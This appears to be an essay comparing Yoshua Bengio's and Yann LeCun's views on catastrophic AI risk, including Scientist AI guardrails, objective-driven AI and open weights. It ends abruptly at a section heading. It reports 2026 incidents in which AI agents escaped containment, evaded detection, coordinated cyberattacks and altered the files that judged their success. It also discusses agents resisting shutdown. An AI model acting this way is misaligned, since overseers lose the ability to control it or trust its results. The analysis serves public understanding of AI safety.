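Bengio wrote his 2024 essay after a year of debates, many of them with LeCun, whom he calls a friend. He kept hearing the objection that human-level AI is too far off to regulate. He replies that nobody knows when it will arrive, and that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. He also points out that most researchers, himself included, failed to foresee ChatGPT. His argument about legislation is strong, because it holds even for someone who expects human-level AI to take twenty years. The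 ChatGPT example is weaker support, since experts who forecast badly can expect advances too early as well as too late. Rules written too soon may also fit the wrong technology, a concern Bengio himself held before 2023.

Bengio thinks machines that match human ability could go far beyond it, which some people doubt. He adopts Hinton's argument about digital computers and adds one of his own. If a system matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night, and together they might get from human-level AI to superintelligence in a matter of months. This is a serious possibility, but the speed is uncertain. The copies would also need computers to run their experiments, and they would have to share whatever machines the company owned. They may also share the same blind spots.

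Bengio disputes the claim that companies will build safe AI because they want to, and that existing laws will deal with those that don't. He says fossil fuel companies and the makers of thalidomide show that profit can pull firms away from the public interest. He adds that lawyers already find legal loopholes, and that a superintelligent system would be better at finding them than any team of lawyers.

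Bengio describes engineers giving a system a goal, G, and a safety specification, S, probably in ordinary language. Suppose S includes "do not mislead customers". If G is to raise a company's sales by 5 percent and the product is good, the system can satisfy both. If G is to double sales of a poor product within a month, honest methods may not be enough. The system then searches for something that raises sales and still fits some reading of S, such as an advertisement in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is false. A more capable system searches better, so it finds more of these gaps.

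This explains why greater intelligence could make an imperfect rule less effective. The examples of drugs and fossil fuels don't show that law is useless, however, since thalidomide led governments to write stricter laws that made medicines safer. Bengio's own remedies also rely on law, and he supported California's AI safety bill in 2024. His reply is a good argument against relying on existing laws, and it is strongest for systems so capable that legislators could not keep patching the rules.

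Supporters of open weights argue that if everyone has powerful AI, the many well-meaning users will defeat the few malicious ones. Bengio thought in 2024 that open publication probably still did more good than harm, since it let academics study safety. He objects to it for future systems that could cause a catastrophe, and compares releasing them to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. A developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that other people already hold. Outnumbering attackers may not protect the defenders, because some weapons favor whoever strikes first. A rogue system could develop a virus in secret and release it everywhere at once, and defenders would have to look for a cure while people were dying.

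Bengio's argument about irreversible release is sound. But in making the comparison with a virus, he assumes part of what he has to prove, because a dangerous genome has few uses and a general-purpose model has many. Keeping weights secret also gives a few companies immense power, as Bengio admits. He would put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards and let trusted researchers examine the models under supervision. OpenAI also keeps the weights of its leading models secret, and this did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

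The last objection is that worrying about extinction repeats Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Such reasoning can justify almost anything. Bengio replies that AI risk involves neither a tiny probability nor an infinite loss. The median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent, and many possible disasters would cause terrible but finite harm.

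The structure of Bengio's argument is sound. At a 5 percent risk, the case for precaution follows the same reasoning as insuring a house. The argument's weakness is the 5 percent figure, which is a summary of opinions. Bengio trusts it "to some extent", roughly as he would trust economists' long-term predictions, and says that it should not drive policy alone. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion will still see the argument as Pascal's wager. In a 2026 interview, which 80000_Hours quotes in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said that "even a 1% chance" of something going really badly wrong was not acceptable to him. Most of his disagreement with LeCun is about whether the chance is anywhere near that high.

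### Scientist AI

Bengio wants to change what developers build as well as how fast they build it. In February 2025 he and his colleagues published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which proposes a system called Scientist AI. Unlike an agent, it would only explain what it observes and estimate how likely statements are to be true.

The design has two parts. One is a world model, a learned internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to actions. In Scientist AI it generates theories that could explain the data. The other part answers questions by combining those theories, and gives each theory a weight according to how probable the data make it:

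P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data).

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over all the theories. Users would get a probability instead of a confident statement, and Bengio hoped this would give the system a "sense of humility", according to Fortune (2025).

The weighting matters most when Scientist AI acts as a guardrail, its main intended use. Before an agent carries out an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm and blocks it if that probability exceeds a set threshold (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files from a hospital's computer. One theory, with a probability of 90 percent, is that nobody uses the files, in which case deleting them has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm. The other, with a probability of 10 percent, is that a working system still depends on them, in which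 case the chance of harm is 20 percent. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 20 percent, or about 2.1 percent, so a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold blocks the deletion. A system that considered only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent and allow the deletion.

A guardrail is useful only if its estimates are honest, and Bengio thinks ordinary training works against honesty. An LLM learns to write what people write, including their mistakes and lies, and then learns to produce answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead learn from "epistemically contextualized" statements. Roughly, the data would separate the fact that somebody made a claim from whether the claim is true. Bengio's website gives the abstract of a formal safety argument that appeared in June 2026.

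The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), also relies on a condition called consequence-invariance, which means that training must not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start a panic in which depositors withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Without this condition, a system rewarded for such successes could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. It would then be steering events even though nobody had given it a goal.

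Even an honest guardrail would have limits. Its threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk adds up over many actions. If the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of harm and the world's agents take ten million actions a day, the guardrail could still let through up to ten harmful actions a day on average. An agent might also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent. Finally, somebody has to define harm, and Bengio's argument about G and S implies that a capable agent will search for harmful actions that the definition doesn't cover. He can reply that a predictor without goals has no reason to help the agent find them, but the predictor would still have to forecast well enough to recognize what the agent had found.

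### Whether it would stay a predictor

The chief objection to Scientist AI is that companies want agents. A business will usually pay more for a system that repairs its software than for one that estimates whether a repair would work. A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can ask it which action is most likely to achieve some goal, have a simple program carry out that action, and then repeat the question. The combined system pursues a goal even though the predictor has none of its own. Bengio pointed out almost the same trick in 2023, when he wrote about AutoGPT.

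Bengio has come to treat this as an opportunity. In April 2025, he presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He went further a year later in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice group. Wiblin reports that Bengio has extended the design and now believes an honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees.

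If he is right, companies would have a safe product to sell. But the change also makes the safety case harder to prove. The original design was attractive because the system would not pursue any goals. Once the system acts, people have to trust that its predictions of harm are accurate enough to restrain it, and that nobody has removed the restraint. The formal argument applies to a predictor that meets certain assumptions about language and engineering, and developers would still have to show that a real system meets them. Critics doubt that the approach would be so solid in practice, according to Wiblin. They also point out that leading companies are advancing so fast, and spending so much, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

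LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build it, started with 15 employees and $30 million, which he expected to last about 18 months. The Logic, a Canadian news site, later reported a staff of roughly 40 and plans for 100 within a year. On 16 September 2026 the Canadian and German governments awarded LawZero CAN$300 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The money makes a serious test of the idea possible, but no company has to use the result, which is one reason Bengio also wants regulation.

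### His view in late 2026

On 11 September 2026 Bengio offered an explanation for that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and launched cyberattacks together. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he argued that the people who wrote a model's training text were pursuing goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's life are among their favorite themes, so the model picks up those patterns. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely and punished behavior less likely. They reward the model for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways human raters approve of.

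The rewards stop when training ends, but the model keeps acting as if they were still coming. It may flatter a user, since flattery often pleased the raters. Several agents with overlapping goals may cooperate, since that helps each of them. Bengio stresses that words such as "seek" describe behavior and imply nothing about consciousness, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight.

He also applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) recounts his example from the Hugging Face case, in which agents found out how to alter files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded. In their private reasoning, they described this as a way of understanding the system. Bengio had named this kind of tampering as a likely loophole in 2024, before the Hugging Face case. He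 had also argued then that a system which controlled its own reward would resist being switched off in order to keep that control, though this would go far beyond altering a score.

Bengio calls his explanation a set of hypotheses. It implies that misbehavior could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train them. That would be hard to test cleanly, because companies are also running more agents and giving them more access. Others blame the incidents on poor containment. Bengio rejected that view in the Financial Times, calling it a "dangerous myth" that better cybersecurity would be enough. The two explanations are compatible, though. Stronger barriers might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, whatever made the agents attempt it, but a more capable agent might still have found a way through.

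Over 2026 Bengio became more hopeful about a technical solution but less hopeful about the companies. In January he said his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). By 15 September he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI.

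In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio said he was confident that people could create AI that demonstrably stayed under their control. He rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them in a race, saying the race results from their own choices, but he told governments not to count on the companies to slow down. He asked for licensing, compulsory liability insurance and independent proof that a system is safe to train as well as to release. Insurance would give companies a reason to prevent accidents for which a court could award damages. It would do little to prevent extinction, after which nobody could make a claim, so the requirement to prove safety before training matters more to his argument.

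In an article for Transformer, he also urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If many did, the companies would lose expertise and some respectability, but also the people most likely to object from inside. His tone had not softened by 24 November, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

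## Yann LeCun: why he rejects the warnings

Bengio's case for precaution works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above zero, and LeCun thinks it is much lower than that. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

LeCun accepts that superhuman machines will come. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he told James Manyika, a senior Google executive, that there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. But he denies that LLMs will reach that level, that it will happen suddenly, and that such machines would try to take over.

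### How soon machines could match people

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) predicted that machines would surpass people and added that "we should welcome that not fear it". But he expects this to take a long time. At a summit in New Delhi in 2026, he said it might happen "in the lifetime of some people here, possibly not in mine", according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026). On 1 April, he told an audience at Brown University that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced they were on a good path to human-level AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

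His evidence is the history of the field. Each time researchers found a new method, some of them predicted that a computer would be the smartest thing on the planet within ten years, and by his count they have been wrong four or five times in 70 years. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date for superintelligence, but a weaker reason to dismiss a 5 percent chance, because several false alarms can come before a true one. LeCun has also underestimated a method himself. He told Manyika he had not expected that simply predicting the next word would work so well.

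LeCun dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is specialized. A $30 gadget can beat a person at chess, for example. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that he still expects machines that would meet most people's definition of AGI. His objection to the term therefore has little bearing on how dangerous such machines would be.

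### What he thinks LLMs lack

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun says this works for language because the vocabulary is finite. He spent at least ten years trying to train networks on video in a similar way, hoping that to predict what happens next, they would have to learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. But nobody can list every possible next frame of a street scene, down to the leaves and passers-by, or give each one a probability.

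He concludes that an intelligent system has to learn which details to ignore. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and he thinks all intelligence depends on finding simplified descriptions of this kind. In his view, a machine won't learn to find them for the physical world from text alone.

In the Harvard lecture, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the text used to train an LLM at the time. He assumed about 16,000 waking hours and two million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 10 bytes a second. But a count of bytes doesn't measure how much each byte teaches, which is also a weakness of Hinton's comparison between copies and speech. Most of what reaches the eye barely changes from moment to moment, and people born blind come to understand the world well without any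 of it.

LeCun also argued in 2024 that errors pile up. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000. LeCun called models that generate text one token at a time "doomed" without a major redesign. His calculation assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that the model can never recover from a mistake. The second assumption can fail if a model notices an error and goes back to correct it.

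By 2026 LeCun accepted that some systems do better by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to choose among them. He told Manyika that this was a very primitive form of search, and that such systems were no longer pure LLMs. That makes his claim harder to test, because if an LLM with search keeps improving, his critics will say that LLMs were a road to superintelligence after all, and he can attribute the improvement to the search.

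His other complaint is that developers cannot foresee every question. They hire experts to write good answers and retrain the model on them, but people can ask an unlimited number of things. A model that has seemed brilliant may fail on a simple question because nobody trained it on that version of it.

LeCun's most frequent examples are physical. Nobody has built a household robot that can clear a dinner table without training, as a ten-year-old can, or a car that can teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. These gaps are real, but an AI system without physical skills might still do great damage through computer networks, or by persuading people to act for it, as Hinton fears.

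### Objective-driven AI

LeCun's alternative is objective-driven AI, a design in which a system plans by minimizing fixed objectives, some of which are safety limits. LeCun (2023) presented it at MIT in July 2023 in much the same form as at Harvard eight months later. The system works in four steps:

1. Perception turns what the sensors pick up into an abstract description of the present state of the world.
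2. The world model predicts the state that would follow from an action the system is considering.
3. Cost functions score the predicted states. The task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail objectives add a penalty for every unsafe state along the way.
4. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost, and the system carries it out.

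In symbols, the world model f predicts each state from the one before it, so that s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on. The planner looks for the actions a₀, a₁, … that minimize

task(s_T) + guardrail(s₁) + guardrail(s₂) + … + guardrail(s_T),

where s_T is the final state.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot coffee across a kitchen where a toddler is playing. The direct path takes 6 seconds but passes close to the child, and a detour takes 10. If the task cost is the time in seconds and the guardrail adds 1,000 for coming within a meter of a person, the direct path totals 1,006 and the detour totals 10, so the robot takes the detour. An LLM's developers have trained it to make bad outputs less likely, but on its own it doesn't predict what each output would lead to and compare the results before it chooses.

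This difference matters a great deal to LeCun. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said a system has to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise nobody could ensure that it acts safely (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). The guardrails would also be immutable, so a user could not argue the system out of them.

Engineers already use this kind of planning, called model predictive control, when they can write equations for the machine they are controlling. LeCun wants a system to learn its world model instead, using his joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns an observation into an abstract description, and a second network predicts the description of what comes next. Training has to prevent the encoder from giving every observation the same description, because prediction would then be easy but useless.

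Long plans need several levels of description. In LeCun's example, someone in an office at New York University wants to go to Paris. The upper level of the plan is to reach the airport and take a plane, and a lower level includes getting down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the whole architecture as six modules, including a "configurator" that sets up the others for each task.

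The standard objection is that somebody has to write the guardrails and may leave gaps. In the kitchen example, the robot might find that a loud noise takes 2 seconds and frightens the toddler out of the room, clearing the direct path. The whole plan takes 8 seconds and breaks no rule, so it beats the detour. Bengio describes the same problem in his argument about a goal G and a safety specification S. A contributor to the LessWrong forum warns in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that making human pain a cost, for instance, could lead directly to catastrophe. A powerful enough system could reduce pain by keeping everyone sedated.

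Mistaken predictions are a separate danger. If the world model fails to foresee that the toddler will run into the robot's path, the guardrail won't stop the robot. LeCun's design can allow for uncertainty by planning for the worst case, much as Bengio's guardrail considers several theories at once. Both proposals use a learned world model to check an action before it happens, but Bengio wants the predictor to have no goals of its own, whereas LeCun wants to build an agent that plans.

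One of LeCun's reasons for not fearing LLMs is that they can't really plan or predict the consequences of what they do, but his own research is meant to produce machines that can. If he succeeds, that reason will no longer apply, and safety will depend mainly on the guardrails.

### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

LeCun also believes that a very capable planner would not want to rule. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and wrote that it doesn't supply the goal. In their view, people associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from violent primates, among whom clever individuals gained status and had more offspring. They argued that evolution gave animals a survival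 instinct, but that AI systems, which did not evolve, can be intelligent without one.

Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They suggested that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and AI, notes the argument's odd implication that people might have reason to fear intelligent beings that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not the ones they build themselves.

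The argument works well against the claim that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but Hinton and Bengio don't rely on that claim. They worry about instrumental subgoals, and LeCun's own design shows how one could arise. If the coffee robot predicts that someone will switch it off halfway across the kitchen, it also predicts that the coffee won't arrive, so a plan that prevents the switch-off gets a better score even if the robot has no survival instinct. A guardrail could penalize such plans, but then safety would depend on the guardrail rather than on the absence of evolved drives. In a CBS News interview, Bengio separated intelligence from goals, as LeCun does, but drew the opposite conclusion, that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they come from people or from the AI itself.

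Although LLMs did not evolve, Bengio thinks they pick up a concern for self-preservation by learning from text written by people who did. LeCun came close to granting this in 2024, when he listed behaving properly among the things LLMs are bad at, explaining that "they mimic behaviors from the training set". He would presumably answer that machines should be trained on something other than human writing.

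Some scientists also expect AI systems to start evolving. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains the mechanism with pests and bacteria, which survive to reproduce if they are best at escaping attempts to destroy them. Software that copied itself with small variations could change in the same way. Three biologists and AI scholars warned of "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Boudry rejects their argument in *What Does AI Want?* For now developers decide which models to copy, so selection favors what they and their customers like. That protection would weaken if systems began to copy themselves without permission.

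### Gradual progress and ordinary engineering

In Seoul, LeCun opposed the calls to slow AI development that had followed warnings from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. He said AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule over people. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report for the Korean site iNews24, also quotes him as saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

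LeCun doubts that AI could speed up its own development very much. In a 2026 keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that LLMs were smart only in coding and mathematics. (In 2024 he had still listed mathematics among their weaknesses.) A computer can check a program or a proof automatically, so a system can learn from its own successes, and he thinks self-improvement hardly works anywhere else. One objection is that AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so rapid gains there could speed up everything else. LeCun believes, however, that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and no program can check automatically whether a new idea about intelligence is a good one.

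LeCun would rather build than wait because engineers made jet engines reliable by building them, testing them and investigating what went wrong. Bengio doubts that people would get many such chances with a system more intelligent than they are. Aviation is also one of the most heavily regulated industries, and authorities certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. "Proper safety standards" are missing for AI, according to Hinton and Bengio, so LeCun concedes quite a lot to them by comparing it to jets.

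LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs (train them a little further) so that they don't give dangerous answers. In 2024 he had called LLMs "not controllable" and wanted systems that were safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His complaint about unforeseen questions also applies to fine-tuning, which may cover the common dangerous requests and miss the strange ones.

His statements about agents show a similar tension. At Brown he said it might be dangerous to let them act when they can't predict the results, but he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the summer's incidents, which he blames on badly designed containment. These statements are consistent if he expects accidents but thinks today's systems are too weak to turn an accident into a catastrophe. He said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. That is a reason for calm about 2026,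 but it gives little reason for calm about the machines he expects to surpass people.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

LeCun's disagreement with the rest of the industry contributed to his departure from Meta. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the journalist Steven Levy at the VivaTech conference in Paris that Mark Zuckerberg had supported research on world models at FAIR, Meta's basic research laboratory. But in 2025 Zuckerberg set up a new unit between FAIR and the team responsible for Meta's Llama models, and FAIR was drawn into short-term work. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. LeCun says he left without bitterness.

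LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is named after "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans. He is its executive chairman, and by April 2026 it had raised more than $1 billion to develop world models based on JEPA. He calls people who expect bigger LLMs to become superintelligent "LLM pilled". He thinks they all agree because AI companies hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of the companies can risk trying something else. Meta, his former employer, now takes a very different view. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

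LeCun's view of an AI takeover has hardly changed since 2019, but he now seems less worried about other dangers. In 2019, he and Zador wrote that people would almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, and they cited an estimate that it could displace 47 percent of American jobs in the long run. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that LeCun dismissed predictions of mass job losses in May 2026 and said there was "nothing qualitatively different" about this technological revolution. In his UN keynote, he said that people had greatly overstated the danger of criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

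### Open models and the printing press

LeCun worries most that a few companies will control what everyone knows. He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he thinks every assistant has biases, as every newspaper does. He told the UN that having a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all would be very dangerous for democracy and for cultural and linguistic diversity. He wants models with open weights that any country, company or university can adapt, so that people can choose among many assistants as they do among newspapers.

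At Meta, LeCun argued for publishing the weights of Llama 2, and he says Zuckerberg agreed after weeks of debate. He is now chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to train a large open model across many countries. Each participant would train on its own data and share only the resulting changes to the weights, a method called federated learning. This method is similar to the averaging between copies that alarms Hinton. LeCun hopes it will let smaller countries build a model together without handing over their archives.

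LeCun calls limits on access to AI "medieval obscurantism" and compares them with attempts to hold back the printing press. At VivaTech he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had both resisted printing, and that printing nevertheless brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. However, NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) notes that a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic by 1706, that Sultan Ahmed III authorized one in the Ottoman capital in 1727, and that historians doubt some accounts of the earlier bans.

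The analogy also depends on LeCun's view that LLMs spread existing knowledge and create little that is new. It weakens as models do more by themselves, because an agent can carry out a network break-in that a book can only describe. Nor does it address Bengio's objection about irreversible release. But LeCun's point about power still holds, and Bengio accepts it.

LeCun also defends openness on scientific grounds. Researchers who publish have to survive criticism from people outside their own company, and he thinks those who work in secret end up fooling themselves. He told Manyika that it was "complete BS" to suppose that ten people working in secret could solve human-level AI. He accepts a little restraint, though much less than Bengio wants. He said a laboratory could set a higher bar for publishing work close to a finished product, for reasons of safety or geopolitics, but that this would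 slow its own progress.

### His charges against Amodei and effective altruism

LeCun's attacks on people who warn of catastrophe have become personal. He told Forlini that effective altruism, a philosophical movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to humanity, was "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and that its followers in AI companies suffer from "paranoia" that leads to bad decisions. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". He also said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy, a charity aligned with effective altruism, but is "totally into it". He noted that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, the charity's co-founder. Amodei has denied following effective altruism, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views.

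At VivaTech, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2, a 2019 model, to get governments to ban open models and to stay in control. He also claimed that Amodei had left OpenAI because he would not have control there.

Amodei had answered the charge about open models in July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. But he did not sign a letter from Jensen Huang against "premature restrictions" on open weights, which Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google signed. One of his reasons, according to the Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, is that a capable model might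 help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building defenses would take years. As for leaving OpenAI, Amodei has said that he and his colleagues had developed strong convictions about what increasingly powerful models would mean, including for national security.

Amodei has proposed compulsory testing, not a ban, so LeCun's charge overstates the proposal. Testing could still burden open models more than closed ones, because a company can add safeguards to a closed model after release but can't add them to copies of an open model that other people hold. A strict enough test might keep some open models from being released.

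LeCun has suggested both that Amodei is deluded and that he exaggerates his warnings to get rivals banned. These explanations don't fit together well, because a deluded person would believe his own warnings and presumably wouldn't be exaggerating them. LeCun also said in May that chief executives had a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, and in October that their talk of extinction was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". People can have mixed motives, but none of these explanations accounts for the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom runs a company that sells LLMs.

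## Where other honored researchers stand

Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and John Hopfield share much of Hinton's and Bengio's concern. LeCun suspects that such warnings are marketing, which fits some company executives better than it fits these three, who are academics. Other scientists of similar standing side with LeCun. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, sides with neither group, because he expects machines to take over from people and thinks nobody should try to prevent it.

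| Name | Honor | Position | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence, 2022 | Superintelligence could end human control or human life | 24 November 2026 |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award, 2000 | AI could escape human control | July 2025 |
| John Hopfield | Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024 | Uneasy about systems nobody understands | October 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Fellow of the Royal Society, 2022 | Future AI will need "unprecedented measures" | July 2026 |
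| Demis Hassabis | Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2024 | Development should slow down | September 2026 |
| Andrew Barto | Turing Award, 2024 | Companies release AI too hastily | March 2025 |
| Richard Sutton | Turing Award, 2024 | Machines will succeed people, who should not resist | September 2025 |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | IEEE Neural Networks Pioneer Award, 2016 | Fears of AI are misplaced | May 2023 |
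| Fei-Fei Li | Queen Elizabeth Prize, 2025 | AI should augment people; extinction talk is overblown | October 2026 |
| Andrew Ng | IJCAI Computers and Thought Award, 2009 | Extinction warnings are science fiction | 22 October 2026 |

IJCAI is an international AI conference, and the IEEE is an association of engineers. Yao, Hopfield, Barto, Sutton and Schmidhuber made their statements before the incidents of summer 2026, so they may think differently now.

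### Those who share the alarm

Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is the lead author of a standard AI textbook. In the interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described a slow and a fast way to lose control. In the slow one, office workers at every level of companies and governments teach AI systems to do their jobs, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take the work back. In the fast one, a powerful system identifies people as a threat and destroys them.

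The slow version could happen without a machine that wants anything, so LeCun's argument about the drive to dominate doesn't apply to it. It is also easier to reverse, at least early on, because people who notice it can still change course.

As an example of a fast catastrophe, Russell has suggested that a superintelligent system might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. When asked for more detail, he replies that chimpanzees couldn't list the ways humans might wipe them out, according to *Doomsday tech*, a September 2026 AFP report in Prothom Alo. He has a point, but it means critics can't refute him by ruling out particular scenarios. He told AFP that these fears don't concern current systems, and that over the next year or two the greater danger is misuse, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack.

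Russell has a remedy of his own, which he described again in ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview from November 2026. He wants AI systems that are never completely sure what people want. Suppose an assistant is about to sell the old furniture in a customer's attic. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she will be pleased, which it values at +10, and a 30 percent chance that she will hate it, which it values at −20. If it goes ahead without letting her intervene, the average result is

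0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1.

If it leaves her free to stop it, and she does so whenever she would hate the sale, the average result is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7.

The assistant therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone. This answers the argument that any agent with a goal will resist shutdown. But the advantage disappears once the assistant is certain what its user wants, and it can reverse if the assistant believes that she often misjudges her own interests, as a system much more intelligent than its users might well believe.

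Russell disagrees with LeCun most sharply about open weights. He told the Estonian interviewer that within a year open models could become so capable that publishing them would be like handing a weapon to billions of people. Since nobody can stop copies from spreading, he wants manufacturers to build locks into the chips.

Yao, a Chinese computer scientist, won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation. In May 2024 he, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others warned in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In July 2025 he and Hinton signed a statement in Shanghai calling for international limits on AI behavior that developers could verify. A leading Chinese scientist therefore takes the danger seriously, which is relevant because Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would never agree to one. His position doesn't show what Beijing would accept.

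Unlike Hinton, Hopfield signed the March 2023 call for a six-month pause. After winning the Nobel Prize, he told reporters that as a physicist he was "very unnerved" by a technology whose limits he couldn't understand. He compared the danger to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that is invented to help soldiers cross mud but ends up freezing the oceans. Hopfield's concern rests on fewer assumptions than Hinton's, because a system whose behavior nobody can predict can do great damage without seeking control.

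Sutskever, who worked with Hinton on the 2012 ImageNet network, now leads the AI company Safe Superintelligence. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Sutskever wrote that "the problem statement is real", but also that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

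Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won his Nobel for AI that predicts protein shapes, and he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. By mid-September 2026 he had joined Altman, Amodei and Musk in calling for slower development and regulatory review, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. His worry is more credible because he has more reason than most to believe in AI's benefits. He still builds AI, which Bengio would consider a choice.

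### Those who think the danger is tiny or overstated

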